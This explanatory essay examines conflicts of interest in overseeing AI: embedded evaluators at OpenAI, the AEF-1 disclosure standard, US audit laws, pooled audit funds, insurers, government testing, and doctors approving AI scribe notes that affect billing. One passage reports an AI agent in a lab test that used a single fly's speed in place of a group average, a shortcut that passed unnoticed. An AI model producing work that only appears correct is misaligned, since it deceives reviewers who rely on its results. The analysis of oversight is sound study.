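Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Under other terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The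 terms also allow Apollo Research to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may prevent leaks, but it also means that employees cannot report a problem to the evaluators without OpenAI finding out.

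Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce also says its access does not compare to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners and voluntarily did something useful, but did not keep Altman's promise.

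Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is an odd choice of independent evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but a developer that might make another offer still has influence over an evaluator's owners. A ban on holding the developer's shares would not remove that influence.

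### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators use a checklist to state whether their work met each condition. Two of the conditions are that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The checklist also asks whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

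The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's members are too close to the industry to be independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he also criticised in a second post on 3 December.

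In the second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, and the journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. He gives three examples:

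- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

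The first case is the most serious, because the evaluator stood to gain from Anthropic's goodwill at the time. But Bak-Coleman's source for it is METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks without the checklist requiring it. The same assessment also disclosed Anthropic's heavy redactions, which an applicant eager to please would have had reason to play down. In the other two cases, an old job might make someone sympathetic to a former employer or resentful of it, but it also provides knowledge that outsiders lack. None of the cases shows that a conflict changed a finding, but in each one a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed a conflict that the checklist exists to reveal.

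Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires disclosure of a competitor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator the following year. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor might be too harsh rather than too lenient, or might pass on secrets.

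He also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. No form of disclosure could, because developers would still decide who gets access. His last objection is that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors seem a weaker influence than job offers, because their money often reaches the evaluator through a charity and people who pay for AI safety work may want to hear about dangers. Still, disclosing large donors' stakes would take little effort and would let readers judge the influence.

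METR's own conflict policy is broader than the checklist. METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the account would trust the assessment materially less. This question covers job talks, friendships and donors. The weakness is that METR judges its own conflicts, and people can badly underestimate their own bias, as the Pittsburgh agents did.

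### Audit laws and the White House accord

Several US laws and proposals would make outside checks more common. Many rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against set criteria.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers | Who picks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | A yearly audit for large frontier developers from 2028 | Not specified; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
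| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | An assessment every six months for the largest developers | The developer, from IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |
| California SB 813 | Accounts differ | No compulsory evaluation | The developer, if it wants one |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The developer |

Kalkar and colleagues report that California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. They say that organisations that want to be IVOs must get a state agency's approval by 2028, but developers do not have to use one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed. It describes a version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The two accounts conflict, though the legislature may have passed a weaker version after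 the essay appeared.

How well the Illinois law works could depend on how "financially independent" is defined. A $600,000 fee is 60 per cent of the income of an evaluator that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.006 per cent for a consulting firm that earns $10 billion. A rule based on the share of income that comes from the developer would favour large firms, which are also more likely to have other business with that developer. Accenture might pass such a test more easily than a small specialist with no other connection to Anthropic.

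Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord. They agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Besides hiring an auditor, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. But the companies set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm on 30 December. The accord will probably produce more audits, but it leaves developers free to shop around for them, as issuers of mortgage securities did for credit ratings.

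### Disclosure, equity bans and cooling-off periods

The least disruptive remedy lets developers keep choosing their evaluators but limits the relationship between them. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

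One proposed framework defines four levels of audit, with stricter requirements for auditors as an audit claims to provide more certainty. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company says and make ordinary conflict disclosures. At the second, they gather their own evidence over several months, observe cooling-off periods and must not depend too much on one client. The third level, which the proposal describes as very difficult to achieve at present, requires someone other than the audited company to pay. A reader who knows an audit's level can therefore judge how far the auditor could have resisted pressure.

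Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not take part in an evaluation if they or an immediate family member own direct equity in the company being evaluated. They would also forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they check, as US law has done for financial auditors since 2002. Otherwise an evaluator might be lenient with a developer to win a larger contract for fixing the faults.

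Such limits take few resources to impose, and an equity ban removes one motive completely. But they exclude people from a field that already has too few. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff. By their figures, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so someone who waited two years after leaving a developer would have missed about 12 releases. A six-month wait would keep more of the person's knowledge of recent models current, but would do less to weaken loyalty to the former employer.

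Disclosing conflicts of interest does not exclude any evaluators, but the coin-jar experiments showed that it can make biased advice worse when the adviser cannot avoid the conflict. An evaluator can refuse a fee or sell shares, but it will still need access to the next model. Disclosing that dependence may only make everyone feel that they have dealt with it.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues would take both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from developers. Their plan works roughly as follows:

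1. A law makes developers pay fees into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. One body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. A separately governed administrator runs the fund.
3. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the access they need.
4. A committee with fixed terms and conflict rules checks the bids for quality before comparing their cost. If several IVOs qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
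5. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks the skills, but cannot choose another.
6. The fund pays when the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
7. The body that approves IVOs later reviews a sample of their work, some of it chosen at random. A reserve in the fund pays for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator can veto.

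Much of this plan resembles the Gujarat trial, where assigning pollution auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work made them far more truthful. But the trial fixed the auditors' fee, while this plan lets IVOs compete partly on price, so a low bidder might win the contract and then save money by testing less. Checking quality before price should reduce that risk, but only if the committee can tell whether a bidder's testing plan is thorough.

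Under the plan, an IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not get a passing result by withholding records. An arbitrator would issue binding decisions on disputes over access. This would reduce a form of dependence that disclosure cannot, because an IVO would no longer need the developer's goodwill to see its next model.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. Auditing the six companies in the accord at $5 million each would cost $30 million, less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

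Finding enough people to do the assessments is harder. Suppose all six companies needed an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act would require of the largest developers. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years, to study one kind of danger. Twelve assessments of that size a year would take 24 person-years. If each needed ten such teams to cover other dangers, the total would be 240, close to the whole field of a few hundred people that Brundage and colleagues describe. Chiodo's approach would take even more people, since he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

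A small field would also weaken the effect of assigning evaluators. If only three organisations can do the work, a developer will keep meeting the same ones, and the evaluators' staff may still hope to work for that developer. Rotation also increases the risk that developers raised in the publication dispute, because it sends evaluators from one company to its rivals. A ban on working at two developers at once would reduce that risk but worsen the shortage. The fund could pay to train new evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues set aside money for this, but training takes years.

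Most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet, and a legislature would have to create them, possibly over the objections of the companies that would pay. A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. For example, Meta set up a trust, initially with $130 million, to pay for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on the company to add more.

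### Insurers with their own money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring independent verification organisations (IVOs). An insurer has to pay for the damage it covers, so it has a financial reason to assess the risk carefully. Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 1 per cent chance of having to pay all of it, which gives an expected cost of $20 million. If the true chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million, so the mistake costs the insurer $80 million on average. An evaluator on a fixed fee loses nothing directly from the same mistake.

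The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money, much like the pay scheme that made Indian loan officers more careful by charging them for bad loans. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so an IVO would bear almost none of the harm from a careless approval.

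Insurance works much less well for the largest disasters. If a fault could do $20 billion of harm and the policy covers $2 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $18 billion. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover, it might not find an insurer willing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have already been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. Insurers also have little past data on AI disasters, so their prices would partly be guesses, and competition for customers could push those prices down.

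An insurer also pays only if a court holds the developer liable, so it has little reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. The proposal therefore depends on liability law and cannot replace it. Insurers would also have to compete for the same few experts who understand frontier AI.

### Government testing

A government can pay its testers from taxes and use the law to obtain access. It can also act on what they find, using legal powers that private evaluators lack. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available.

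Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but their superiors may want to control what the public hears. The Trump administration declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models. Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports while the government carried out an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some of this secrecy may have good security reasons, but outsiders who see neither the criteria nor the results cannot tell a careful review from a lenient one.

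A government may also have other dealings with the developer. When US officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company was still in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of Claude. The dispute may not have influenced the decision, but an independent tester would not have had that conflict. A government could just as easily be too lenient if it wants to use a model or wants its own country's companies to stay ahead.

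Where testing is voluntary, governments also depend on developers for access. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A law requiring access would solve that problem in one country, but testers elsewhere would still have to ask. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that changes of government, budget limits and salary caps can weaken a public body. If the state pays specialists far less than developers would, government testers have at least as much reason as private ones to hope a developer will offer them a job.

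## Professionals paid for the AI output they approve

A doctor who uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to medical visits and drafts the notes, may approve 20 drafts in a day, while an evaluator inside an AI developer may spend months on one model. GAO cites a survey in which the share of American clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026. Insurers pay for the visit, not the signature, but a clinic normally cannot bill until the doctor signs the note, and the amount depends on what the note contains.

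### From a visit to a payment

An ordinary office visit in the US leads to a payment in four steps:

1. The scribe records the conversation and drafts a note with the symptoms, diagnoses and plans.
2. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it.
3. The doctor, a specialist coder or another program chooses a billing code. For a patient the clinic already knows, the codes run from level 1 to level 5, depending on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took.
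4. The insurer pays the fee for that level or disputes it.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient for a sore knee and also changes the dose of a blood pressure drug. A note that mentions only the knee may support billing at level 3, while one that includes the drug may support level 4. According to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026), insurers that pay for one level less than the doctor billed save about $50 per visit on average. If a scribe moves 5 per cent of a doctor's 3,000 annual visits up a level, the practice earns about $7,500 more a year.

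A doctor who owns the practice keeps that money. An employed doctor may receive part of it, because many employers base pay on relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare uses to set fees. Hospitals gain similarly from inpatient stays, since they usually receive one payment per stay, which is larger if the record lists complications.

The doctor therefore has a conflict of interest when reviewing the draft. If the scribe lists a blood pressure problem that the patient mentioned but the doctor did nothing about, deleting it takes time and may cost the practice $50. Leaving it in does the doctor little harm unless someone investigates, because the insurer pays and passes the cost on to employers and patients. In the halting model's terms, the doctor has a larger share of the gain than of the harm.

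Hospitals may buy the software partly for this extra income. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) write in *Policy brief* that sellers that used to promise to save doctors time now also promise revenue. One of them, Ambience Healthcare, advertised in July 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

### Billing before and after adoption

The most careful comparison comes from UCSF Health, a university health system in San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The study adjusted for patients' health, the length of visits and other factors. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than they otherwise would have, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's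 rates.

The two groups' billing followed similar trends before adoption, so the adopters' billing does not seem to have been diverging already. But physicians chose whether to use the software, and those who planned to see more patients may have been more eager to try it.

By UCSF's figures, RVUs rose by 5.8 per cent and visits by 2.8 per cent. Extra visits, which are real work, therefore account for about half of the increase in RVUs. The rest came from billing more per visit, which could mean more services, fuller notes or exaggerated notes.

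Companies that sell scribes report larger effects. Dai and colleagues cite one seller, Abridge, which reported an 11 per cent rise in RVUs for physicians' work at Riverside Health in Virginia. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) repeats a figure of $1,004 per clinician per month from another health system, about four times the UCSF result. That figure comes from a report on the website of the seller, Suki. Sellers have little reason to publicise customers whose revenue stayed the same.

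Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. All six moved towards higher codes between 2018 and 2024, but the study did not compare them with systems that had not adopted the software, and AI scribes were still rare for much of the period. New coding rules in 2021 also changed how doctors determine the level of a visit.

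Insurers have looked mainly at hospital stays. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They grouped hospitals by how fast their share of complex cases had grown, not by whether they used AI. The growth coincided with the spread of AI tools, but the study cannot establish that the tools caused it.

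| Data | Comparison | Change in billing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,565 physicians at UCSF Health, 2023 to 2025 | Adopters and non-adopters, before and after adoption | 5.8% more RVUs a week for adopters |
| One health system using Suki's scribe | Before and after adoption | 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits by established patients |
| Six health systems with scribes, 2018 to 2024 | None without scribes | Share of established patients' visits at levels 4 and 5 up by 7 to 12 percentage points |
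| Hospital claims to Blue Cross insurers, 2022 to 2025 | The tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex cases, and the rest | Share of complex cases up by 13 points, against 4 |

In September 2026 the insurers' association estimated that hospitals' AI coding tools had cost its members an extra $942 million over two years, without a matching increase in treatment. Its vice-president of clinical affairs conceded that some of the increase might be correct coding but thought overbilling more likely (quoted in Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The companies that make the tools reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

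### Overbilling and fuller records

A higher bill can be more accurate than a lower one. Riverside told Healthcare Brew, in *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, that doctors often write notes long after an appointment, forget part of what happened, and so don't bill for it. A scribe that reminds the doctor about the blood pressure drug corrects an underpayment. Overbilling, which the industry calls upcoding, means charging for a more serious condition or more complex work than the patient's case justifies.

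Billing records alone cannot separate the two, because an honest level 4 claim looks the same as an inflated one. The UCSF study found no rise in the share of claims that insurers denied, but this is weak evidence that the codes were correct. Insurers do not observe the visit, and a detailed note can support a high code even if it describes something the doctor did not do.

Wennberg and colleagues tried to address this by comparing diagnoses with treatment. At hospitals where recorded anaemia after childbirth had grown fastest, the share of maternity stays with that diagnosis rose from 4.0 to 12.3 per cent in three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. If many more women had been seriously ill, transfusions should have risen more.

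But doctors treat many milder cases with iron or monitor them, and a critic of the study told HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, that a missing transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis. The hospitals had also started at about half the rate of the others, so some of the increase could have been catching up, but they ended well above the 8.2 per cent recorded at the others.

One insurer checked patients' charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent of maternity stays. Fewer than 20 per cent of the cases it examined met the clinical criteria for anaemia. This is much better evidence of overbilling than the claims data, but it comes from a single system that stood out nationally for its growth in complex coding. The insurer also had a financial stake in the result, and the audit did not establish whether AI had suggested the diagnoses.

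Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation for the higher codes at its six systems, because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or doctors in unrelated organisations. That argument is weak, because all six systems face the same fees and each could drift towards higher codes on its own. The doctors would not have to be dishonest either. They might sincerely come to see a borderline visit as complex, like the loan officers who rated loans as safer when their pay rewarded approval.

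None of these studies can show how much of the increase associated with AI is overbilling. A nationwide study of Medicare claims, due for completion in December 2026, should help in part because it will separately measure scribes' effects on the number of visits and on how doctors code them (McDill, 2026). But claims data may show that codes rose without showing whether the higher codes were right.

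Recordings of visits could help show how much of the increase in billing with scribes corrects underbilling and how much is overbilling. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. A health system could also give scribes to half its doctors at random, record visits in both groups with patients' consent, and have independent coders judge the recordings without knowing who had a scribe. Suppose the coders find that 48 per cent of visits in each group should be billed at level 4 or 5, while doctors without scribes bill 40 per cent at those levels and doctors with scribes bill 50 per cent. Then 8 points of the 10-point increase would correct underbilling and 2 would be net overbilling. The coders would need other evidence for physical examinations, which audio mostly doesn't capture.

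### Insurers as a second check

Insurers already check doctors' codes, but they save money when they find a code too high. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This may stop some overbilling, but it can also underpay doctors who did the work and wrote only a short note. The Peterson institute warns that cuts may hurt small and rural practices that never gained from the software.

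Insurers can also profit from fuller records, because in Medicare Advantage the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association accuses these insurers of upcoding and attributes hospitals' own higher codes partly to changes in the coding rules. To be independent, a checker would have to be paid the same whether it raised, lowered or kept a code.

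Even perfectly accurate billing codes could raise premiums. If insurers set their fees when doctors routinely forgot to record a tenth of their work, recording all of it raises spending even though patients receive the same care. Insurers could offset this by lowering fees, but a dispute over that would be about prices rather than a failure of oversight.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, physicians check AI decisions about patients they have not examined. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

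In the first stage, the physician can prevent a bad prescription by rejecting the draft, but by the time of a later review the patient may already be using the cream. The early stages can also miss rare errors. If one patient in 1,000 received an unsafe prescription, there would be a 61 per cent chance that the first 500 included no such case. Moving to samples may still be reasonable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for heart drugs.

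There appears to be no public information on who pays the reviewing physicians, whether they earn a salary, an hourly rate or a fee per prescription, whether they hold shares in Nolla Health, or whether rejecting a prescription affects their income.

These details could change how the physicians behave. A fee for each approved prescription would reward leniency, while a fee for each review, whatever its outcome, would reward speed instead. Suppose the fee is $10 per review and the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week. Reviewing all of them would cost $4,000, and reviewing a sample of 20 would cost $200. Moving to samples would save the payer $3,800 a week and reduce the reviewers' income by the same amount, so neither would be a neutral judge of when the AI was ready for the change.

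### Reviewers without time, knowledge or authority

People can miss an AI system's mistakes even when they have no financial reason to approve its work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those averages across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

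By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. A doctor could likewise approve a plausible note without noticing that one of its findings came from a misheard remark.

Passi and Singh argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can and cannot do, see its actions, control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. An approval button provides only part of this. They also warn that reviewers can take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. Their fieldwork was in a laboratory rather than a clinic, so it does not show how often doctors miss errors, but the conditions they describe apply to anyone who signs AI-written work.

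Doctors most obviously lack the time to check an AI scribe's notes. A 15-minute visit at 150 spoken words a minute produces a 2,250-word transcript, which takes nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 20 of them a day would take three hours. GAO cites a study in which scribes saved clinicians two minutes per appointment, so a doctor who checked every word would lose far more time than the software saved. Doctors therefore have to check the notes mostly from memory, although poor memory is one reason to use a scribe.

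Billing also affects how doctors spend their time. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians added details to drafts partly to meet billing requirements. One said that oncologists had to "list everything, just to be able to bill". Doctors may become better at finding missing details than unsupported ones, because adding a missing detail can secure a payment, while deleting an unsupported one usually earns nothing.

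Doctors can correct their own notes but may have little say over the software that writes them. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians described hospital trials that ended before they could properly assess the tools. A doctor who keeps deleting the same invented finding needs someone with the authority to change the settings or stop using the product. If that person's budget depends on the extra revenue, the conflict of interest remains at a higher level of the organisation.

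A salary that does not depend on billing codes would remove doctors' direct reason to accept an inflated note, but would not give them more time to read it. Dai and colleagues would require doctors to actively review each diagnosis and billing item, with no automatic acceptance. If that added one minute to each of 20 visits a day, it would take 20 minutes, slightly more than one appointment. If the hospital kept the same number of appointments, doctors would have to do the extra checking in their own time.
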